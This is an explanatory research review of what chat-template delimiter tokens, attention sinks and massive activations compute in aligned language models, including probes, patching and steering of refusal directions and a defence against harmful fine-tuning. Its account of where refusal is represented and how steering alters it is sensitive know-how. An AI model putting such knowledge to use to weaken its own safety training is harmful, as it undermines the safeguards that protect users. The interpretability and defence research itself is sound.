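# What chat template and delimiter tokens compute inside aligned language models

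## Chat templates and how a token can hold information

A chat model is a large language model that developers have trained to answer messages and, in most cases, to decline harmful ones. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that even after chat training the model only continues a sequence. Because a sequence has no built-in speakers or turns, software converts the conversation into one before the model receives it, inserting fixed tokens that name each speaker and close each message. This pattern is called a chat template.

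Researchers who study the internals of chat models can often tell from the vectors at the template's inserted tokens whether the user asked for something harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tokens as structural delimiters that training does not fill with meaning of their own, which is the ordinary view and is good enough for most engineering purposes. It is less clear whether the model stores information at these tokens and uses it later to decide what to do. The information might also be there simply because the tokens come after the user's text.

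### One question in three formats

Suppose a user types "How do I make tea?" and there are no earlier messages. The table shows the resulting sequence in three formats, with the markers described in words. The Llama 3 format comes from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The ChatML (Chat Markup Language) format is the version in *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models. The format for Gemma 3 and earlier comes from Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*.

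| Part of the sequence | Llama 3 | ChatML | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | begin-of-text token | none | none shown |
| Role marker for the user | start of header, "user", end of header, double newline | start of message, "user", newline | start of turn, "user", newline |
| The user's text | How do I make tea? | How do I make tea? | How do I make tea? |
| End of the message | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token, newline | end-of-turn token, newline |
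| Assistant header | start of header, "assistant", end of header, double newline | start of message, "assistant", newline | start of turn, "model", newline |

A role marker is the token or short run of tokens that names the speaker of the text that follows. The assistant header is the role marker at the end of the prompt, and it makes a reply the most likely continuation. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. The closing template tokens are all the tokens between the user's text and the first token of the reply. Llama 3 has five: end of turn, start of header, "assistant", end of header, and a double newline. ChatML and Gemma also have five, if each line break counts as one token.

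In the Llama 3 sequence, positions 1 to 5 hold the begin-of-text token and the user's role marker. Positions 6 to 11 hold the five words and the question mark, which is the last instruction token. Positions 12 to 16 hold the closing template tokens.

Only some of the tokens in a chat template are special. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* breaks a short ChatML string into seven numbered tokens. The start and end markers have reserved numbers (100264 and 100265), while "user" and "assistant" are ordinary vocabulary entries, the same ones used for those words in ordinary text. A role marker therefore combines tokens that occur only in templates with a word that appeared often in the model's training data before chat training.

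Templates vary more than the table shows. Qwen's template inserts a default system message (standing instructions that come before the user's text) when the developer supplies none, and Gemma 3 has no system role. Meta renamed the header and end-of-turn tokens in Llama 4. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new turn tokens, a system role and a separate channel for the model's reasoning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model that delimits its reasoning with tokens its developers deliberately left out of the special set, so that other software can find them in the decoded text. According to *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), when reasoning is switched off in Qwen3, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block followed by a line break, which is the final position.

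Researchers often report results for "the last token" or "the token after the instruction", but these phrases can refer to different positions. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, defines the post-instruction position as the last token of the whole prompt. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, follow that work but measure at the end-of-turn token. In Llama 3, this token is four tokens earlier, at position 12 instead of 16.

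### What each position can contain

These models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token position, the residual stream, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions; the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms what the position already has. In the notation of Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, slightly condensed, the vector at position $t$ changes in layer $\ell$ as

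$$x_{\ell+1}(t) = x_\ell(t) + a_\ell(t) + m_\ell(t),$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output.

Attention is the only route between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector, and position $i$ takes in a weighted average of the values at other positions. The weight on position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right),$$

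with $d_h$ the length of the query and key vectors. The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask: zero when $j \le i$, minus infinity when $j > i$. Minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero, so no position receives anything from a later one.

The opening markers cannot hold information about the user's message, because it comes after them. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on that position's own token. Attention at position $j$ uses only positions up to $j$, and the MLP uses only the vector at $j$. So if the vector at every position $j$ depends only on tokens 1 to $j$ when it enters a layer, the same is true when it leaves, and therefore at every layer. In the tea example, the vectors at positions 1 to 5 are the same whether the user goes on to ask about tea or about explosives. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the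 opening part of the template out of its analysis of safety behaviour for this reason.

The token at position 1 is the extreme case because it can attend only to itself. It can't summarise the prompt unless the mask is lifted. *BOS Summary* (2026) does this in models that take images and text, for the first token alone and in one layer, while the model processes the prompt. The mask blocks only information from later text, so in a conversation's second round, the marker before the user's new message can hold information about the whole first exchange.

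By contrast, each closing template token (positions 12 to 16) can draw on the full question and any closing tokens before it.

The template also fixes what comes after the user's end-of-turn token, so predicting it takes no knowledge of the question. Developers commonly compute the fine-tuning loss on the assistant's tokens only, in which case the fine-tuning gradient reaches the vectors at positions 12 to 15 only through later positions that attend to them. This makes it plausible that these positions store information, but it isn't evidence that they do.

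Information held at a position stays available throughout the reply. During generation, the software stores the keys and values of every earlier position at each layer in the key-value cache, so it doesn't recompute them for each new token. The thousandth token of the reply can use the key and value from position 12 as readily as the first can.

Attention in a given layer reads the vectors that enter that layer, so if layer 20 writes something at position 12, later positions can read it only from layer 21 onwards. No other position can read what the final layer writes. That output affects the rest of the reply only through the next token the model produces.

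### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a position holds and whether it matters.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. The researcher collects vectors from one position and layer over many prompts and labels each prompt, for example as harmful or harmless. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ predicts the label from the vector $x$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The usual score is the AUC, which is the chance that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

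A high score shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but not that the model does. In their comparison of 36 model checkpoints, Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness could be predicted from MLP outputs well above chance. Yet adding those outputs to the residual stream made harmful and harmless prompts no easier to separate, perhaps because the attention output had already supplied the same information.

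A probe can also learn something other than the label. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* describes a direction built from 20 pairs, such as making a bomb and making a candle, which separated its pairs perfectly in six models. When the post's author varied danger and phrasing independently, phrasing accounted for about 61% of the variance along the direction, and danger for under 1%. This is one person's analysis and deserves some caution, but the failure it describes is common. Husieva and Alvarez guard against a related failure by training on 100 topic-matched pairs, so that a direction cannot separate the pairs just by detecting that a prompt is about chemistry.

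Activation patching tests for cause. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a single internal value with the value from a different input, and measures the change in the output. Leong and colleagues write the effect as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

In their example, the clean input is a question about how to make a bomb, and the other input is a question about how to read a book. They match the two prompts in token length so that positions line up. The metric $m$ is the probability that the model complies. If carrying over the vector $r$ from one closing template token raises $m$ sharply, then the state at that position influences the model's decision for this pair of prompts.

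But the transplanted vector carries every difference between the two prompts, including topic and tone, so a large effect shows that the position matters but not which of those differences caused the effect. A small effect is also hard to interpret, since another position may hold a copy of the same information.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, to test whether the model's behaviour changes. Often $v$ is the difference between the average vectors of two groups of prompts. Because the researcher picks the direction, steering can test a more specific claim than patching. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses steering to distinguish two directions. Steering along one leads models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the other tends to produce refusals without changing that judgement.

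A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so steering experiments need a control. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) has a good one. Steering along its chosen direction changed behaviour both ways, in proportion to the strength of the steering, and steering along random directions did not. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction or that it is the only one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, although earlier successes with steering had encouraged the idea that there was just one.

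### Four tests for a scratch register

In this report, a position is a scratch register if the model writes information there that varies with the input, keeps it, and later reads it to determine its behavior. This definition gives three tests: variation, persistence and use. A fourth test, specificity, checks whether any token in the marker's place would do the same.

The variation test checks whether the state at a token's position differs from one input to another. It rules out the opening markers of a conversation, and any pure attention sink (a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning) whose state stays constant. For the closing template tokens, passing the test is almost worthless as evidence. They come after the user's text and attend to it, so their vectors will differ between prompts in almost any model.

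Keeping information at a token also takes little extra computation, because the key-value cache stores every position's keys and values by default. But later layers can overwrite what earlier layers wrote at a position, leaving it readable in only some layers. The entry can also stay in the cache but lose influence, because attention weights sum to one and are spread over more tokens as the reply grows. *BOS Summary* is motivated by this problem in long replies. Convincing evidence of persistence would show that the information can still be recovered, and still has an effect, well into the reply.

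The main difficulty is establishing whether a model uses the information a token holds. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, show that a token's vector can vary with the input and still have little effect on the output. They studied image generators that receive their prompts as vectors from a Qwen language model, including the vectors of its five closing template tokens. They averaged those five tokens' vectors over 100 prompts and used the average to replace the real vectors for 40 other prompts. This changed the vectors by about 36% in relative size, but the images barely changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

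Inside the generator, the same tokens took on a different role. They picked up the depicted object's identity from the image, and interventions showed that later layers relied on them to maintain it. This finding does not carry over to chat models, because image generators of this kind let text and image tokens attend to one another freely. Researchers can still use the same procedure on chat models, swapping or averaging a token's state and checking what breaks.

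To test whether an effect is specific to template tokens, they must be compared with some other token at the same position. A comma after the user's text could also draw on the whole question, and if it worked equally well, the effect would be due to coming last rather than to the template. Deleting the template tokens is a poor test of specificity. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the closing template tokens, but deleting them also puts the model in a format absent from its chat training.

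Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, use a better design to study whether models point out errors in their own reasoning. They keep a wrong claim identical byte for byte and change only what surrounds it. The claim appears with no wrapper, in bare brackets, after a text prefix, in an XML-style tag that names no role, or in a full role tag. They ran this comparison on arithmetic problems with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Part of the rise in explicit corrections came from having any boundary, and the role tag added more. Without the three middle conditions, they would have attributed the whole rise to the role.

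A marker can pass this last test without being a register. Omitting the assistant header shows that it has an effect of its own, but it signals the same thing for every question, that a reply comes next.

### The last token before the reply

The last closing template token, position 16 in the tea example, seems to pass the tests of variation and use for an uninteresting reason. The model predicts the first word of the reply from this token's final vector, so the vector must encode that word, and the first word often indicates what kind of reply is coming.

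*SDialog* (2025), which documents a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports the probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assigned to the first token of its response. On harmful requests, "I", as in "I can't help with that", had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

Now consider a probe at that position. The model computes its score for each possible next token as the product of the final vector $h$, after a normalisation $\phi$, with an output vector $w$ for that token. The log-odds of "I" over "Here" are then

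$$(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Here}}) \cdot \phi(h),$$

which is itself a linear probe. It comes with the model, and it would sort refused prompts from answered ones fairly well before anyone trained anything. A trained probe that does the same at position 16, in the late layers, has shown little beyond the fact that the model is about to say "I". Steering and patching there have a similar weakness, since changing the vector changes the first word, and the rest of the reply follows from the first word whether or not any later token attends to position 16.

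This problem affects much existing work because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, researchers conventionally take their measurements at the last token. Clusters of refused and answered prompts at that position could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

Researchers can distinguish whether a request is harmful from whether the model refuses it by testing harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They can also force the same first word in every run and then alter the cached keys and values at the template positions. If the rest of the reply still changes, later tokens must be drawing on those positions directly. Looking at earlier layers is less useful than it might seem, because preparation for the first word may begin well before the final layers.

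The cleanest option is probably to use earlier positions in the template. At positions 12 to 15, the next token is the same for every question, so information about harm or refusal at the end-of-turn token cannot help predict the token that follows.

In models that reason before answering, the two roles of the last token are split between two positions. When reasoning is on, the model predicts the first word of its reasoning at the end of the prompt, and the first word of the answer may come thousands of tokens later. Weng and colleagues therefore measure at the answer boundary, the position immediately before the first visible token of the answer. In an ordinary Llama 3 exchange, this is the double newline that closes the assistant header. In a reasoning model, it is usually the end of the reasoning block, and the confound then applies there instead.

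## Attention sinks and massive activations as constant signals

In many language models, the first token of the prompt is an attention sink, meaning that it receives more attention than any other token, although its vector cannot depend on anything the user writes. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads.

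In a chat prompt, the first token belongs to the template, and so do many of the newlines that can also act as attention sinks. The best evidence is that the model keeps nearly the same values at these tokens whatever the user asks. Those values are important in a sense, but because they barely vary, the tokens fail the variation test for a scratch register, however much attention they receive.

### Why softmax needs somewhere to put unused weight

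Each attention layer contains many heads, which compute their own queries, keys and values and often specialise. For example, one head might attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, but at most positions that word hasn't appeared before. Softmax still turns the head's scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the head has to spread its whole weight over irrelevant tokens and add the resulting mixture of their values to the residual stream.

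Suppose ten content tokens each have a score of 2. Each gets 10% of the weight, and the head writes the average of their value vectors, $\bar v$. Now add a sink with a score of 6. Its share of the weight is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + 10\,e^{2}} = \frac{403.4}{403.4 + 73.9} \approx 0.85,$$

and the head's output becomes $0.85\,v_{\text{sink}} + 0.15\,\bar v$. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head writes only about 15% of what it would have written without the sink, so it does almost nothing.

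The head can still attend to a relevant content token. If one content token's score rises from 2 to 9, that token takes about 95% of the weight and the sink falls below 5%. The sink needs a higher score in longer prompts. With 1,000 content tokens that each score 2, it needs about 10.6 to keep 85% of the weight.

A small experiment supports this account of where sinks come from. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters to find a planted fact in a string of filler. When the training loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average. When the loss covered only the answer, it received 4.9%, and the models found the fact about equally often. With the answer-only loss, most positions no longer have to produce a useful output from irrelevant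 context. The models were tiny and neither version was good at the task, but the first token's share was close to 5% in all three answer-only runs, while it ranged from 9% to 46% in the full-loss runs.

### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the tokens that attract this attention also have a few very large values in their residual-stream vectors. They count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output qualify. The largest was 2,622, and the median magnitude was 0.2.

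In that model, the massive activations always fall in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. From layer 3 on, most of the attention goes to those two tokens.

To find out what these values do, Sun and colleagues set them either to zero or to their average over 100 text sequences. They made this change only at the layer where the values first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They then measured accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity on three text collections. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

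| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
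| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. So these models need the massive activations, but only their average values, not the small differences between inputs. The values work like the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$.

This is strong evidence that those coordinates don't encode a persona or a refusal decision. A refusal state has to differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Setting a value to its mean removes any such difference, so if later layers depended on it, the model's behavior should have degraded.

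There are two gaps in the argument. One is that Sun and colleagues tested plain text and question answering, and a model could lose its ability to refuse without predicting Wikipedia any worse. I wouldn't expect

 that ability to sit in these coordinates, though, since their values vary by only about 5% between inputs in the 7B model and 1% in the 13B model.

The other gap is that the experiment replaced only the massive values and left thousands of other coordinates at the same token alone. Those coordinates could hold something, but later layers can hardly read it. Before each attention or MLP step, these models rescale the vector to a standard length:

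$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

In LLaMA2-7B, $d$ is 4,096, and the two massive values at the first token average 2,557 and −1,507. These two values alone give the vector a length of about 2,970. After rescaling, they become roughly 55 and −32, while an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. At an ordinary token, the same coordinate would be on the order of a hundred times larger after rescaling.

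Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models, this time with a beginning-of-sequence token at the front. Replacing the massive activations with their mean again did no harm. The effect of setting them to zero varied by model. WikiText perplexity rose from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B, and only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. So some models can do without massive activations, and the rest seem to need only a constant value in their place.

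### Which token takes the role

Sun and colleagues sorted the models they examined into groups by the tokens that carry massive activations.

| Models | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 | first token only |
| LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat | first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | first token, delimiters, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of" |

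Whether the first token develops massive activations usually depends more on its position than on its identity. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every token in the vocabulary at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. Over 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there but rarely did at later positions. The remaining tokens were mostly rare characters the models had hardly seen in training.

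*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) gives an example in which Mistral-7B's massive activations appeared at the first full stop rather than the first word. Inserting a beginning-of-sequence token at the front moved the activations from the full stop to that token. When the token was inserted after the full stop instead, the activations appeared at both. In Llama-2, by contrast, massive activations depend on the starting position, not on the beginning-of-sequence token.

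Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the effects of token content and position more cleanly. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Erasing the first token's content left 99.7% of the sink in place, while giving that token the second position's vector left 3%.

Qwen models have no beginning-of-sequence token, so a ChatML prompt opens with the start-of-message marker, which is part of a role marker. As the first token, this marker has the same vector in every conversation. It probably has massive activations too, since 99.93% of the vocabulary does in that position in Qwen3 8B. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's whole vector in Qwen3-4B pointed in nearly the same direction across inputs from different tasks once the massive activations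 had appeared.

It is less certain whether the later template tokens become sinks, especially the newlines. In a model that follows the LLaMA2-7B pattern, only the first full stop or newline becomes a sink. In ChatML this would be the newline after the first role name, well before the assistant header. The closing newline would then have ordinary activations and could carry information about the request. In a model like Mixtral, where many delimiters qualify, the closing newline might also have a massive activation, although Sun and colleagues found most of the affected tokens early in the sequence. Researchers who probe a closing template token can check for a massive activation by comparing the token's largest coordinate with the median.

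### How one early layer creates the constant

Work since 2024 has explained why the values are nearly the same each time. In the Llama and Qwen models that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* examines, one or two early steps, mainly MLPs, write the massive activations into the residual stream. Later layers add comparatively little to those coordinates, so the values persist until one or a few steps near the end cancel them by writing similar values with the opposite sign.

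The MLP in these models multiplies two linear functions of its input, after passing one of them through a gating function. For the affected tokens the gating function changes almost nothing, so the output is approximately quadratic. In the coordinates that become massive, one direction $s$ dominates:

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2.$$

The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$ but have different multipliers $\lambda_k$. When a token's vector aligns with $s$, these coordinates all become massive, in fixed ratios set by the multipliers. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so they don't produce massive activations.

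The first token aligns with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Attention there reduces to a linear transformation that is the same for every prompt, and training has shaped it so that its output points towards $s$. Full stops and newlines align with $s$ for a similar reason, because several heads in early layers attend mostly to the token itself at these positions, whatever comes before it. After the rescaling step, the vectors of all such tokens in Llama 2 7B are almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. Their keys are therefore almost identical too, and some heads have queries that match those keys better than the keys of any content token.

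Shi and colleagues independently came to much the same explanation. They traced the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalisation step and the MLP together amplify the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* locates the source in the layer 7 MLP of the larger Qwen3-8B.

Instruction-tuned models also depend on this mechanism. Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights that produce the five largest values inside the MLP responsible for the massive activations, about 0.0005% of Llama 3 8B's parameters. The instruction-tuned version then repeated the user's prompt instead of answering. If those weights had specifically supplied a refusal state, the model might have stayed fluent but stopped refusing. However, this was one illustrative prompt, and a general collapse would hide any narrower effect.

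### Sinks without massive activations, and models without sinks

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* separates the two by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one design choice changed at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
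|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Two of the designs nearly remove or greatly reduce the massive activations but keep the sinks. Training only on long contexts makes sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grows tenfold. None of these changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. So massive activations are one way for a model to form sinks, and a model that can't use them forms sinks another way.

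According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, GPT-2's attention sink depends on a learned query bias, the first MLP's processing of the position vector, and the structure of the key weights. Other architectures lack at least one of these components but still have sinks.

The gate removes the need for a sink. It multiplies each head's output by a number between zero and one that depends on the current token's vector, so it can reduce the output to near zero when the head has nothing to contribute. A fixed gate does not help, because the gate must suppress the head's output at some positions and let it through at others.

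Rizwan and colleagues report the best-known figures for gated attention, which come from Qiu and colleagues. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A version with one gate value shared by all heads reduced the activations, but the first token still received 30.1% of attention. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their own tiny models. Their gates stayed mostly open after a short training run, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so this result is weak evidence about large models.

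Some released models, including Kimi K3, already use gated attention. Heavy attention to a template token would be more interesting in these models than in Llama, because their heads no longer need a place to put unused attention weight.

### Could sinks tag or store information?

One view is that attention sinks only absorb unused attention. Rizwan and colleagues describe another, in which the model stores information at a sink and retrieves it later. Both views predict the same attention pattern, so attention maps alone aren't enough to tell which is correct.

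The first token can't be a staging area for information about the user's request, because the causal mask stops it from attending to later tokens. At a later delimiter with massive activations, the rescaling step suppresses almost everything except the constant. Delimiters without massive activations are more plausible staging areas, and some separators do summarise the text before them.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan proposed a subtler version in 2025, called "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and each of them receives the sink's value vector as a tag, which later layers can use to pick out the group. The value vector can be constant, but it can't be close to zero. In a given head, token $i$ receives $A_{i,\text{sink}}\,v_{\text{sink}}$ from the sink. If one group gives the sink 80% of its attention and another gives it 10%, the first receives eight times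 as much of the same vector, and a later head could tell them apart.

So a sink could help compute something specific to the prompt while its own state stayed constant, because the information would be in the tagged tokens. Patching the sink's vector from a harmful prompt into a harmless one would have no effect, but patching the tagged tokens might have a large one.

It is less clear how often this happens. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the sink tokens contributed nearly the same vector to every other token, which would do little to distinguish those tokens. But they illustrated this with only two three-word sentences, so individual heads may well still tag tokens. The gating results give the rival reading some support, because only an input-dependent gate can replace sinks. This suggests that the amount of attention on a sink varies usefully with the context.

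### Does attention to sinks track safety?

If the amount of attention on a sink varies with context, it might vary with harm. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to defend against harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads training data containing harmful examples and the resulting model loses its safety training.

For each head, they measure the average attention that other tokens pay to the sink. They do this for harmful prompts with harmful answers, and again for harmful prompts with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence,

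$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals}).$$

About half the heads have a positive divergence and half a negative one. Liu and colleagues propose that the heads with positive divergence are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. Their defence, called Surgery, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes positive divergences to zero or below.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. The even split between positive and negative heads is what one would expect if the sign meant nothing. When the share of harmful training data rose from zero to half, the number of positive heads in one set of models rose only from 553 to 580. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads from each group, but they report the result inconsistently. According to a heading, disabling positive heads reduces harmfulness, but according to the text beneath it, harmfulness increases.

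Sink divergence could also partly reflect response length if refusals are shorter than harmful answers. It averages over all tokens, and early tokens give the first token a large share of their attention by default because they have few others to attend to. Ran-Milo and colleagues exclude the first half of each sequence for this reason.

Liu and colleagues also compared their grouping with one based more directly on harm, which sorts heads by whether their activations are larger for harmful answers or for refusals. The two groupings disagreed on about half the heads, including 508 in one model that appears to be Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the two measures are not identical, but the result is also consistent with the measures being unrelated. Both groupings split the heads roughly evenly, so unrelated groupings would disagree on about 512 heads,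 give or take 16. The comparison grouping may also be a poor measure of harm, since it uses only the size of the activations and ignores their direction. Either way, the comparison does not support the sink-based grouping.

When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on data with 10% harmful examples, the Surgery defence reduced the rate of unsafe answers to malicious instructions from 27.6% to 8.9%. The best of the six competing defences reduced it to 14.8%. Accuracy on the customer's task, school mathematics, was 68.5% with Surgery and 64.7% without a defence.

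But the penalty also trains the model on pairs of harmful answers and refusals, and another way of contrasting them might work just as well. Liu and colleagues tested one that penalises differences in activation size instead of attention to the sink. At its best setting, it reduced unsafe answers to 9.4% in Llama 3 8B, almost as low as Surgery. The gap was larger in Gemma 2 9B, at 11.6% for the alternative and 8.2% for Surgery, although the alternative kept more accuracy on the customer's task (81.0% against 77.1%). Most of the protection therefore seems to come from contrasting harmful answers with refusals during training, and at most a modest part from the sinks.

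## Separators and register tokens that carry content

Attention sinks in language models are nearly the same for every input. Image models also have tokens that attract a lot of attention, but those tokens contain plenty of information about the input. Researchers concluded that a network can repurpose an uninformative token to store information, and they added spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose. Punctuation marks and the labels in few-shot prompts seem to store information in language models, so the markers in a chat template might too.

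### Registers in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other token.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. In its largest version, about 2.4% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background, where discarding the patch's own content loses little information.

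Linear probes suggested that the model discards local patch information in outlier tokens. A probe predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were better for classifying the whole image. A classifier identified the type of aircraft in 79.1% of pictures from a single outlier token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch token and 87.3% from the class token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy was 69.0% from an outlier and 65.8% from an ordinary token.

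Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant tokens and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. They trained models with a few added register tokens, which start from a learned vector, contain no part of the image, and are not used in the output. The outliers disappeared from the patches. DINOv2's score on one object-discovery test rose from 35.3 to 55.4, because the method depends on clean patch features. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%.

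In a replication titled *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) narrowed some of these claims. They found outliers in small models as well as large ones, and patches in one DINOv2 model that received heavy attention without having long vectors.

The probes are good evidence that these tokens contain global information, but they don't show that later layers use it. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, came closer to testing this. In the image model OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers to a small set of neurons, fewer than ten of which were consistently active in the MLP of layer 6. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero at every other token, the outlier moved to the chosen token. This worked even with an extra token that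 was initialized to zeros and absent from training.

Moving the outlier to the extra token left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons without moving the outlier, accuracy fell by about 20%. In DINOv2, the extra token also carried information about what the image showed. A linear classifier reached 84.5% accuracy using the extra token, the same as with an original outlier, compared with 73.3% using an ordinary patch from the centre.

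So the model needs an outlier somewhere, but it may not need the information about the image that the outlier contains. Silencing the neurons removes both the large values and that information, so it can't show which the model needs. According to Jiang and colleagues, a bias in the attention step can take the outlier's place, and a fixed bias would contain nothing about the image. A better experiment would keep the outlier's large values and average out the part that varies between images. Vision registers clearly pass the variation test for a scratch register, but without that experiment it is uncertain whether they pass the test of use.

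### What carries over to text

The idea of spare tokens came from work on text models. Darcet and colleagues credit it to Memory Transformers, a 2020 design that added memory tokens to translation models and improved the models' performance.

An image register can sit anywhere in the sequence, but a chat model's causal mask requires a text register to follow the content it collects. Separators and closing template tokens meet this requirement, as would an assistant header re-inserted after a passage to check that passage for harm.

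The closing template tokens also resemble a patch of plain background in an image. The template fixes what follows most of them, so the model can use them to store other information.

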